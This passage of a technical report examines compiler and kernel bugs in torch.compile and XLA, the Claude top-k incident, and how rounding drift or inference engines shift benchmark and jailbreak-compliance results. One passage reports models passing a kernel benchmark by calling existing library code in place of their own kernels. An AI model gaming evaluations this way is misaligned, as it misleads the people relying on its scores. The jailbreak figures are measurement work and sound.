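| Other | 10 | 8.6% | 7 | 3 |
| **All** | **116** | **100%** | **77** | **26** |

**Operator bugs** arise when torch.compile translates an operator into simpler ones or into low-level code. Most occur only with an unusual setting or an extreme value. In one case, the compiler put a new dimension in the wrong place when the user gave its position as a negative number, which PyTorch allows. In another, the generated code for a mathematical function lacked a special case and used a less accurate method instead.

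**Memory bugs** often involve aliases, which are different names for the same stored numbers. Changing the numbers under one name also changes them under the other, and the compiler has to keep track of this. The largest subgroup in the record, with 25 bugs, involves operations that overwrite an existing array.

Li and colleagues found a further bug of this kind with their own tool. A function doubles an array x, joins it with a second array to make a new array c, swaps the first two columns of c, and adds x to them. If x starts as [[0, 1], [2, 3]], doubling gives [[0, 2], [4, 6]], and the right answer is

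[[2, 0], [6, 4]] + [[0, 2], [4, 6]] = [[2, 2], [10, 10]].

The compiled function returned [[4, 0], [12, 8]], which is [[2, 0], [6, 4]] added to itself. It seems to have swapped the columns of x as well as those of c.

**Graph bugs** occur when TorchDynamo records the wrong operators or reuses a graph that no longer applies. One model in the record looked up the next entry in the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 each time it ran. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The guards did not track the model's position in the list, so torch.compile reused an old graph. A test that runs the compiled model only once would miss this bug. Such bugs are worrying for language models, which run again for every token they generate.

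**The remaining ten** bugs are easy to overlook because Li and colleagues summarise their results with the three main types, which cover only 91.3% of the bugs. Three concern precision, five concern settings for outside tools such as the GCC compiler, and two are in the Triton compiler. In one precision bug, torch.compile converted the result of a matrix multiplication to fp16 before taking its tangent. This can cause a large error where the tangent function is steep. For example, fp16 rounds 1.5700 to about 1.5703, which changes the tangent from 1,256 to 2,067.

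#### How many of the bugs involve fusion?

Fusion was involved in few of the recorded bugs. Only 16 of the 116 needed a sequence of operators that triggered an optimisation (nine operator bugs and seven memory bugs), and fusion is just one of those optimisations.

One of the sequences is a convolution followed by an addition with a factor, alpha. In PyTorch, this addition returns a + alpha × b. Li and colleagues do not give the code, but a compiler could introduce an error by merging the addition into the convolution and dropping the factor. With a = 1, b = 3 and alpha = 2, the result would be 4 instead of 7.

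The low number could mean that fusion is fairly safe, or that people rarely test it in ways that reveal its faults. Some evidence supports the second explanation. OATest, which looks for optimisation bugs, found many. Li and colleagues found seven new operator bugs with their own tool, and five of them appeared only with a particular sequence of operators.

#### How serious are the bugs?

PyTorch's developers seem to consider a typical correctness bug, in which the output is wrong, more urgent than a typical bug of another kind. Between April 2024 and April 2025, they labeled 296 bug reports high-priority, 138 of which concerned torch.compile. Of those 138, 57 (41%) were correctness bugs and 58 were crashes. In the wider search, correctness bugs made up only 16% of bugs (253 of 1,582), though the two samples cover different periods.

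The most serious example Li and colleagues give is OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They report that a bug in torch.compile kept it from converging in training, meaning that it did not settle on good weights. The bug report they cite is titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0", which suggests that the developers noticed a change in scores on tests run during training, but not necessarily that training failed. Even then, compiling the model with PyTorch 2.7.0 changed the results of an evaluation.

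Engineers at Meta and IBM also found that compiled and uncompiled training gave different results, partly because of the attention operator, according to PyTorch's *maximizing training throughput*. The fix took a few days of intense debugging. To confirm it, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens four times, once without compilation and three times with different settings. Few teams could afford to repeat these runs for every new build.

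A fault in training affects the weights, so any later safety evaluation of those weights will include its effects. But if a fault exists only in the served build, an evaluation of another build will miss it.

Even an obvious fault can be hard to trace. In *Debugging story*, a developer describes a compiled model that generated garbage text. The developer first replaced TorchInductor with simpler back ends, which gave correct output, so the fault had to be in TorchInductor. The developer then ran a tool that shrinks a failing model to a small example, but the tool failed on this model, leaving thousands of operations to search. A subtler fault, such as one that slightly lowers the refusal rate, might not prompt anyone to look for a bug.

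### What the testing tools missed

Li and colleagues ran five tools (NNSmith, NeuRI, DeepConstr, Opera and WhiteFox) on PyTorch versions 2.0 to 2.7. A tool got credit for a bug if one of its test cases failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Together, the tools found 26 of the 77 bugs (33.8%). NeuRI and WhiteFox found the most, with 12 each, and each found seven that no other tool did.

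Of the 16 operator bugs that all five tools missed, 13 involved a single operator that at least one tool had tested, but not with the values or settings needed to expose the bug. The tools missed other bugs because of their testing method. For four of the 15 graph bugs, comparing compiled and uncompiled output once would not have been enough, as with the model that returned 5 three times.

Sarkar cites an even lower figure from an earlier study, in which seven fuzzers for machine-learning libraries found 6.5% of real bugs. That study looked at libraries rather than compilers, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

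Li and colleagues then built their own tool, AlignGuard, to see whether knowledge of past bugs would help. It uses the language model GPT-4o to work out what triggered an old bug and turn this into a rule, such as "if the test contains an alias, overwrite part of it". A smaller model then applies the rule to one of PyTorch's own tests. AlignGuard started from 341 tests, none of which revealed a correctness bug in the latest version of PyTorch.

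The altered tests revealed 23 new bugs: 12 memory bugs, seven operator bugs, three graph bugs and one precision bug. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23, fixed ten, and labeled 14 high-priority. Because small changes to existing tests were enough to find serious bugs that the developers had missed, many more probably remain.

### Why the counts give no failure rate

None of these numbers measures how likely a deployed model is to contain a wrong kernel. Calculating that rate requires a total, such as the number of models or kernels that people compiled and checked, and bug trackers don't record one. A single bug may have affected thousands of models or only the person who reported it.

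The count of 116 is too low because users have to notice wrong output before they can report it, and because Li and colleagues included only closed issues with a confirmed cause. But it overstates the danger to any one model. Many of the bugs involve rare functions or extreme inputs that a typical language model never uses, and the count covers eight versions of PyTorch, while a build uses only one.

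Fuzzers count their tests, but the number of failures depends on which programs they generate. If a fuzzer often uses a faulty operator, it will report the same fault many times, as happened with ONNX Runtime. A served model runs the same few kernels repeatedly, so it may trigger a given fault on every token or never.

Meta has published a figure closer to a failure rate for its own chip, MTIA. Zhu and colleagues report that compiler-generated kernels had an operator-level pass rate of 94.5% in inference. An operator test can fail because of a wrong number, but also because the code does not compile or the chip lacks a feature. Developers learn of these failures before users do, and can use another kernel for the operator. The remaining 5.5% is therefore not the share of kernels that are wrong in a deployed model. The pass rate also gives a rare operator the same weight as one that runs in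 every layer, and it leaves out faults that arise only when the compiler combines several operators.

A company could properly estimate how often its generated kernels are wrong by taking a random sample of its served builds, comparing every generated kernel in them with an accurate reference on real inputs, and publishing how many failed. This would not be technically difficult, but no company appears to have done it.

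### Kernels written by AI systems

Language models can now write GPU kernels too. They write each kernel from scratch and can make a new mistake each time, whereas a compiler applies fixed rules, so fixing one rule corrects every kernel that depends on it.

In *KernelBench* (2025), an early test of generated kernels, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 produced incorrect kernels in fewer than 55% of cases, and other models in more than 70%. The reasoning models did better mainly because their code crashed less often. All the models had about equal difficulty producing code that returned the right numbers.

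Results now depend heavily on the operator. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six models on a range of operators and input shapes. All six passed every test for the nine easiest operators, but the average pass rate was 45.2% for attention, 34.8% for a kernel that fuses normalisation with quantisation, and 22.2% for a fused kernel used in mixture-of-experts models. *KernelBenchX* (2026), a benchmark of 176 tasks run on six GPUs, also found that correctness depends on the type of task. Models had particular trouble when distant parts of a kernel had to work together. Giving them several attempts produced more working kernels, but mostly through small local repairs.

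An AI model can sometimes pass a kernel test without writing the kernel itself. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, the models were supposed to write in a language called FlyDSL, but they could also pass by calling existing library code. Kimi-K2.6 got 23 operators fully right, but its own FlyDSL code took up most of the running time in only 10 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 18 fully right, and its own code took up most of the running time in 6. Calling a library may be sensible in practice, but it inflates a score meant to measure how well AI systems write kernels.

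#### Checks on a single shape

Sarkar argues that the usual checks are also too easy to pass. KernelBench, for instance, tests each kernel on five random inputs, all of the same shape. A faulty kernel can pass because inputs of that shape don't run the faulty part of its code.

Softmax is a good example. A kernel processes numbers in blocks of a fixed size, and if a row is too short to fill a block, it has to fill the empty places with −∞, because e^(−∞) is zero and adds nothing to the total. One faulty kernel in Sarkar's tests used 0 instead, and e⁰ is 1. Take the row 1, 2, 3 in a block of four. The probability of the last entry should be

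e³ / (e¹ + e² + e³) ≈ 0.665,

but the faulty kernel calculates

e³ / (e¹ + e² + e³ + e⁰) ≈ 0.644.

If the row has four entries, no place is empty and the answer is correct. Sarkar's faulty kernel passed all ten tests with regular shapes such as 256, but failed six of ten with awkward ones such as 3. Prompts vary in length, so a served model will routinely process awkward shapes. TorchInductor's kernels also have to mask the end of an array, and a compiler that gets this wrong would still pass the tests with regular shapes.

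Sarkar instead tests each kernel 30 times per data type with different shapes, including awkward ones, and compares the results with a 64-bit calculation. On a set of 24 kernels, this caught all nine faulty ones and passed all 15 correct ones. On a slightly larger set, the test gave the same verdicts across five types of GPU.

Sarkar put the faults in deliberately, so these results do not show how often real AI-written kernels are wrong. Some of the faults also seem too obvious for a reasonable test to miss. One kernel left out the factor 0.5 in GELU, which doubles every output. Sarkar says the usual check passes this kernel because its tolerance is larger than the error, but with inputs of ordinary size, the tolerance would have to be very loose. The softmax example is more convincing, because a test that uses only one regular shape would miss the fault at any tolerance.

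### Is a well-tested compiler enough?

Hardly any programmers check the machine code that a C compiler produces. They trust the compiler because developers have tested it for decades and millions of people use it. One could argue that torch.compile deserves the same trust, in which case a safety evaluation in eager mode would be enough.

The bug record is a strong reason to doubt this. Developers were still confirming serious new faults in 2026, and the best testing tools missed two thirds of a set of known faults. A compiler fault also affected answers from Anthropic's Claude in 2025. Compilers for AI models change rounding on purpose, whereas C compilers normally preserve a program's exact result. torch.compile has passed GCC an option that allows "unsafe" mathematical shortcuts, which led to some of the 116 bugs. Without an exact result to check against, developers have to decide how much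 error is acceptable, and they can miss a fault whose error falls within that margin.

A proof that the compiled graph is equivalent to the original would be a better defence of the compiler than tests, because it would cover every input rather than a sample. Researchers have made progress on such proofs for individual steps of compilation. *TensorRight* (2025) presents an automated method, originally designed for XLA, for verifying the rules a compiler uses to rewrite a graph. *Axon* (2026) adapts the method for a tool that searches for faster versions of a model. It translates each operation into logical constraints and uses a solver to check that the new version is equivalent to the old one.

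For example, Axon may want to move a multiplication by r from before a sum to after it. In ordinary algebra, this is always allowed:

r·a₁ + r·a₂ + … + r·aₙ = r·(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The solver accepts the change because this law is one of its axioms, but the law does not hold exactly for floating-point numbers. If r is 1.11, both terms are 1.05 and each result is rounded to three significant digits, the left side gives 1.17 + 1.17 = 2.34, while the right side gives 1.11 × 2.10 ≈ 2.33. A proof that uses the law therefore shows that the two versions are mathematically equivalent, not that their outputs are equal or even close. The compiled function that returned infinity instead of 1, because a fused multiply-add skipped one rounding, would pass such a proof, since its exponent is zero in exact arithmetic.

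Numerical problems of this kind are common. Of the 23 bugs that Li and colleagues found in low-level code generation, 13 came from unstable calculations or mismatched precision. A solver that treats the numbers as exact would not detect these bugs.

Proofs about rewriting rules also cover only part of the compiler. Even if torch.compile had a proof for every translation of an operator into simpler ones, those proofs would cover only the stage that produced 21 of the 116 bugs. They would not show that TorchDynamo had recorded the right graph, that the guards were complete, or that the generated code read the right place in memory. They would also not cover the Triton compiler, which caused two of the bugs, or NVIDIA's assembler.

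The method in *The Output-Space Hypothesis* compares two whole programs. It records the calculations each program performs, writes the result at each output position as a formula, and checks whether the formulas agree for all inputs. This could catch the missing half-column that random tests overlook. But it works only if the input values do not affect which steps the program takes, which memory addresses it uses, or the shapes of its arrays. Many individual kernels meet this condition, but a complete inference engine does not, because the tokens it generates determine when it stops.

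No published method appears to prove that a served language model's machine code is equivalent to its PyTorch source. For now, a company that wants to know whether its generated kernels are correct has to run the finished build on the shapes and data types its users will produce and compare the outputs with a reference.

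## What happened when a compiler fault reached Claude's users?

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. At first Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual ones, but by late August there were so many that it investigated and found three faults. One was in XLA, the compiler for Google's TPUs. The other two were a routing error that sent some requests to the wrong servers and a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

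Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in more technical detail than the company usually shares. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all of them. The compiler fault affected only TPUs.

### How Claude lost its most likely token

The problem was in the sampling step. Claude uses top-p sampling, in which the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and then picks one of them at random. This requires sorting the tokens by probability. Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more, so the chips have to exchange data during the sort.

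In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, a setting at which it should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround but didn't find the cause until August 2025.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude's probabilities were in the 16-bit format bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively with 32-bit numbers. An XLA setting that is on by default, xla_allow_excess_precision, lets the compiler convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations that should have identified the same token as most likely could therefore run at different precisions and identify different ones.

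Anthropic gives no numbers, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4010. One operation computes the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4010. The next operation keeps only tokens that reach that maximum, but it uses probabilities in bf16, where the nearest available number to 0.4010 is about 0.4004. Since 0.4004 is less than 0.4010, it drops the top token.

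The compiler was allowed to do this, so strictly speaking it was not a compiler bug.

In August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that fixed the precision problem. The postmortem dates this to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. The 26th seems more likely, because the postmortem's timeline has deployments on both days and the one on the 25th was the misconfiguration.

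The rewrite removed the December workaround because engineers believed they had fixed the problem that required it. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the tokens with the highest probabilities. It may miss some of the least likely candidates, which hardly affects quality. With the bug, it sometimes returned what Anthropic calls "completely wrong results" and dropped the most likely token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

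Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and rolled back the change there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, as a precaution. The faulty code was therefore live for nine or ten days on Haiku 3.5, and probably for more than two weeks on Opus 3. Anthropic does not say how many answers the fault affected.

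For a permanent fix, Anthropic switched to exact top-k and ran some more operations in 32 bits, which made the service slightly less efficient. It had chosen approximate top-k for its speed, but found during the investigation that the exact version was no longer prohibitively slow. Anthropic also worked with Google's XLA team on the compiler bug itself.

### Why the same code could be right and wrong

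Engineers reduced the fault to a short program that they could send to the XLA team. The program returned the correct results on a CPU, so the error came from the code that XLA produced for the TPU. A reviewer who read only the source would have found nothing wrong, and a tester who ran the program only on a CPU would have passed it. The CPU result would have been a useful reference only to someone who compared it with the TPU result at an affected batch size.

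Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after top-k and whether debugging tools were on, though these seemed unrelated to top-k itself. Anthropic does not explain why. A likely reason is fusion, which makes the generated code depend on neighbouring operations. A debugging tool that reads an intermediate value can force the compiler to keep that value and so produce different code.

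An engineer could test approximate top-k thousands of times on its own, or with debugging on, and never run the machine code that failed in the live service, so it is hard to say that a test covered the operation. A log of the operators that ran during an evaluation would not settle the question, because the working and faulty versions would appear under the same name.

The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. That fits a fault that depends on batch size.

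No evaluation run before the models' release could have caught the problem. People had been using all three models for months by August 2025, and Opus 3 for well over a year. The compiler bug was older than the rewrite, but it did no visible damage while the workaround was in place.

### Which checks missed it

The fault got through all of Anthropic's usual checks for this kind of change: benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, hands-on testing by engineers, and an initial release to a small "canary" group.

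Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline that users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If the software drops the best token once in a long answer, the model may well continue from the second-best one and still reach the right result. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Above all, the company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

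Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones and by adding a test for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to develop better debugging tools, and it asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

Some engineers thought this was the wrong emphasis. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests". He noted that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only prints its outputs, and that the company planned to rely even more on evaluations.

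Hearn could judge only from the code in the postmortem, and Anthropic may have other tests. But he has a point, because a good test for this fault is simple to write. Approximate top-k may leave out unlikely tokens but should never leave out the most likely one. A program can check this on every call, with no tolerance for rounding, if one token in the input is clearly the most likely. The test would still have to run in the finished build at realistic batch sizes, with debugging tools switched off.

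### How many questions does it take to notice a small decline?

A benchmark score is noisy because the questions are only a sample of those that testers could have asked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper on the statistics of model evaluations, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to tell two models apart, which applies equally to two builds of one model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) states it in a general form. For right-or-wrong questions, with a separate sample for each build, it becomes

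n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d² ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of questions per build, p is the share of correct answers and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a single answer, and the 2 is there because both scores are uncertain.

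To detect a fall from 80% to 79%, each build has to answer

16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01² = 25,600 questions.

Smaller benchmarks can detect only larger differences:

| Questions per build | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 500 | 7.2 points |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points |
| 5,000 | 2.3 points |
| 25,600 | 1.0 point |

A one-point drop in accuracy means 10,000 more wrong answers per million, but a 500-question test would flag it only about 7% of the time, hardly more often than it would flag a change when there was none.

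Testers can use fewer questions if they give both builds the same ones and compare the answers one by one. Questions that both builds get right, or both get wrong, then add no noise. If f is the share of questions that only one build gets right, the formula becomes roughly n = 8f / d². Detecting a one-point fall then takes about 8,000 questions when f is 10% and about 2,400 when f is 3%.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed a test of this kind at Amazon and recommend it for checking new kernels. On about 20,000 questions, the test detected a 0.3-point drop in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score after they switched its cache to 8-bit numbers. They also found that a version of the model with 4-bit weights scored 18% in the vLLM engine, compared with 57% for the original. The drop was much smaller in another engine, so they suspected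 a bug in vLLM.

An evaluation can't detect a compiler fault if none of its questions run the faulty code, however many questions it has, and it needs far more questions if only a few of them do. Suppose a fault lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%, but only at batch sizes that occur for a tenth of the questions. The overall score then falls by one point, and an unpaired test needs 25,600 questions per build to detect the drop. If every question ran at the affected batch sizes, the score would fall by ten points, and 256 questions per build would be enough.

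### Was anyone harmed?

Anthropic does not attribute any harmful output to the compiler fault. It reported worse answers but did not mention any change in how often Claude refused dangerous requests. Outsiders cannot rule out such a change, because Anthropic has not published safety results for the affected builds. The fault could conceivably have caused one, because a model that loses the most likely first word of a refusal may begin its answer differently. The model might equally recover a few words later, as Claude often did from other mistakes.

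### Other incidents

OpenAI had a cruder failure of this type the year before, when ChatGPT began to write nonsense on 20 February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug, and kernels gave incorrect results "in certain GPU configurations". OpenAI reported identifying the problem seven minutes after it announced an investigation, and said ChatGPT was working normally about seven and a half hours later. The fault was obvious from the output, without a test of 25,600 questions. The Claude fault lasted much longer because most of the affected text still made sense.

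A later incident that a company has publicly traced to a compiler or kernel is hard to find. Two well-known complaints about declining quality had other explanations, as far as the companies' accounts go:

- In autumn 2025, users complained about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported for the Codex team that it had found no single large cause. Evaluations on each type of hardware did show slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI took out of service. A sampling bug had also made the model switch languages in mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team did not say whether different kernels were behind the hardware result.
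- In spring 2026, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* lists the causes as a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The programming interface to the models was not affected.

Such faults continue to appear in open-source engines. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 17 real bugs in vLLM and SGLang that had made output worse without causing an error message. Their tool looks for a bug's cause by comparing the faulty engine's intermediate results with a trusted engine's. It identified the cause on the first attempt in 80% of cases, at about $30 per case, and found four new bugs that developers have confirmed. It might have worked less well on the fault in Claude, because recording intermediate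 results could have made that fault disappear.

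## Does a change of kernels change safety results?

The faults in Claude and ChatGPT came from code that gave wrong results. Most differences between builds come from correct kernels that round differently, so fixing bugs will not remove them. If these rounding differences changed how often a model refuses harmful requests, testers could not apply one build's results to another, even if the compiler had no bugs.

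The published tests suggest that drift changes the wording of many answers but changes whether the model refuses in only a few. Settings that inference engines apply without notifying the user have had larger effects. All of these tests used open models, most of them small.

### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

Drift is almost always present. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a test in which NVIDIA's cuBLAS library computed the same row of a matrix product at twelve batch sizes from 1 to 64. At eleven of those sizes, presumably all but the batch of one itself, the bits differed from the result for a batch of one, for every matrix shape and on all three types of GPU.

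Most of these differences disappear when the model picks a token. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the scores matters only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example from two runs of one model on one question. The runs produced identical text up to this point:

| Next token | Probability in one run | Probability in the other |
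|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |

One run continued with "know" and the other with "have".

The whole difference may be a single rounding step. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap between the tokens' scores, and in the first run

49.75 / 43.91 ≈ 1.133 ≈ e^0.125.

The model ran in bf16, in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, "know" was one step ahead of "have" in the first run and tied with it in the second. The step would be about 0.016 in fp16 and about 0.000002 in 32 bits, so near-ties of this kind become much rarer as precision rises.

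From the first different token onwards, the two answers diverge. If drift changes a token with probability q, and the chance is the same at every token, then the probability that an answer of n tokens diverges is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Tokens | Chance of divergence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 32,768 | 96% |

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an illustration. The actual rate depends on the model, the number format and the text, and near-ties are more likely where several phrasings would work equally well.

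A flip is a change of outcome on the same prompt, such as from refusal to compliance, when only the build or batch changes. Answers can diverge without a flip, as when one run produces "I can't help with that" and another produces "I'm not able to help with that", since both are refusals.

#### When does a model decide to refuse?

In many models, the very start of the answer determines whether the model refuses. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of speeding up mixture-of-experts models by running fewer experts for each token, using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to stop a model from refusing. With about two thirds of the usual experts per token, harmful compliance rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE and by 9.5 and 6.6 points in two other models. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than two points, so a test of accuracy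 alone would have missed the problem.

When they then restored all the experts for only the prompt and the first generated token, at most 0.9 points of the increase remained. Leaving out experts is a far cruder change than drift, but the experiment shows how much the result depends on the first token or so.

Drift therefore has few chances to change the decision of a model that refuses in its first few words. At the rate assumed above, it would alter one of the first eight tokens in 1 out of 1,250 answers. The chance is much higher for a borderline prompt, where "I" (as in "I can't") and "Sure" may be almost equally likely. It is also higher for a reasoning model, which writes several thousand tokens before it decides, because a change to any of them could send its reasoning in a different direction.

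### Twelve settings and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues measured how much drift affects scores in mathematics and programming. They used vLLM to run four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including two reasoning models trained by DeepSeek. Each model answered the same questions at temperature zero under twelve settings, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The researchers ran all twelve settings in bf16, fp16 and fp32.

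The table gives the standard deviation of the accuracy across the twelve settings, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | AIME'24: 32-bit | fp16 | bf16 | MATH500: 32-bit | fp16 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | 5.74 | 9.15 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 6.00 | 4.60 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
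| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 1.30 | 1.92 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

People are most likely to quote the 9.15 figure, which needs careful reading. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. Still, if a coin toss had decided whether the model got each problem right, its score would have had a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points. Changing the hardware and batch size moved the score about as much on this small set of hard problems.

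On the 500 problems in MATH500, the same model's score varied by only about one point. Yet in bf16 the text of more than 90% of its answers differed between at least two of the twelve settings, compared with 2.2% in 32 bits. The score changed little because different working often leads to the same final answer, and gains on some problems offset losses on others.

The length of the answers varied far more. On AIME'24 in bf16, the length of a typical answer from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the settings, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Part of this may be because reasoning models at temperature zero sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, so one run may continue to the limit of 32,768 tokens while another run of the same question finishes early.

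Token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more on the A100 than on the L40S. Unexpectedly, they also varied more with small batches than with large ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because small batches need more sequential steps, in which rounding errors accumulate.

Many evaluators average over several random attempts instead of using temperature zero. With 16 attempts per AIME'24 problem in bf16, the standard deviation between settings for the least stable model fell from 9.15 points to 1.7, and with 64 attempts it fell to 0.4. At 64 attempts, the 32-bit version of that model varied more than the bf16 version, so any effect of rounding could no longer be distinguished from ordinary sampling noise.

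None of these problems tests safety. But the results imply that a score from a single attempt at a few long, hard tasks may not carry over to another build, while an average over many tasks or attempts mostly will.

### Five engines and one set of weights

Changing the inference engine replaces many kernels at once. It can also change settings unrelated to kernels, which makes the results harder to interpret.

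Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama), using Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on an H100 GPU. They kept the weights, prompts and number format (fp16) the same, always picked the most likely token, and sent one request at a time. They repeated each test with twelve random seeds.

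The largest gap was 16.6 points, on a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems called GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with the reference and 61.9% with Ollama. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on the same test varied by 10.2 points between engines, while the three Qwen3 models' scores varied by less than half a point.

#### What the defaults caused

Kernels caused very little of the 16.6 points. Pape and colleagues traced most of the gap to two hidden defaults.

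One was an extra token marking the beginning of the text. Ollama inserted it, as did LMDeploy for the DeepSeek model, even though the test was meant to pass the prompt on unchanged. The other was a repetition penalty of 1.1 in Ollama, which makes the model less likely to reuse a token. Such a penalty normally divides a positive score by 1.1, so a score of 20 falls to about 18.2, a change more than a hundred times the gap between neighbouring fp16 numbers of this size. The penalty is also a bad setting for mathematics, where working has to repeat numbers and symbols.

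Correcting the defaults one at a time changed the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score as follows:

| Engine | Original score | Correction | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% | | |
| vLLM | 78.32% | | |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | | |
| SGLang | 78.24% | | |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | Remove extra token | 78.24% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | Remove extra token | 69.22% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | Turn off repetition penalty | 73.54% |

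Adding both gains to Ollama's score would give 80.9%, which is above the reference, so the effects probably overlap. With the corrected score for LMDeploy, the five results other than Ollama's lie between 78.24% and 78.47%, a difference of three problems out of 1,319.

Further tests also suggest that a hidden default, rather than rounding, caused the gap between the best and worst engine for this model. The gap was 16.8 points with batches of four, 17.2 on a different GPU, and 16.3 with random sampling. A gap due to rounding should have changed more, while a hidden default stays the same in all of these conditions.

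#### What the kernels and other optimisations caused

Pape and colleagues also switched off individual optimisations. Some engines, for example, store the results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. This reuse splits the calculation differently and so changes the order in which numbers are added. Turning it off moved GSM8K scores up or down by at most 1.1 points.

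The clearest test of a single kernel involved exact ties between token scores, which can occur because fp16 has a limited set of values. PyTorch breaks a tie by picking the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, but LMDeploy's kernel picked one arbitrarily, depending on which GPU thread finished first. When Pape and colleagues changed the kernel to follow PyTorch's rule, the DeepSeek model's score rose by 0.06 points on GSM8K but fell from 35.9% to 32.3% on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

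That drop of 3.54 points amounts to seven questions. It tied with the effect of Ollama's reuse of stored results as the largest shift from any optimisation in these tests. The effects had no consistent direction, and some individual answers changed even where the score did not. Pape and colleagues looked for a single layer of the model that caused the drift, but found that small differences built up across all the layers.

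They argue that their results are probably a lower bound for real services, which run more optimisations and larger batches. That may be true of the drift, but it is less convincing for the 16.6 points, since a company that serves its own model has a strong reason to notice and remove a setting that lowers the model's mathematics score by 12 points.

#### What happened with jailbreaks

Pape and colleagues ran one safety test, JailbreakBench, on two of the models. It measures how often a model complies with harmful requests in adversarial prompts:

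| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 2.0% | 51.8% |
| transformers (reference) | 2.0% | 48.9% |
| llama.cpp | 2.0% | 48.2% |
| LMDeploy | 2.0% | 47.3% |
| SGLang | 2.0% | 47.1% |
| Ollama | 2.0% | 42.9% |

The DeepSeek model's rate varied by 8.9 points, and Llama's did not vary. Pape and colleagues conclude that the choice of engine is an overlooked security variable.

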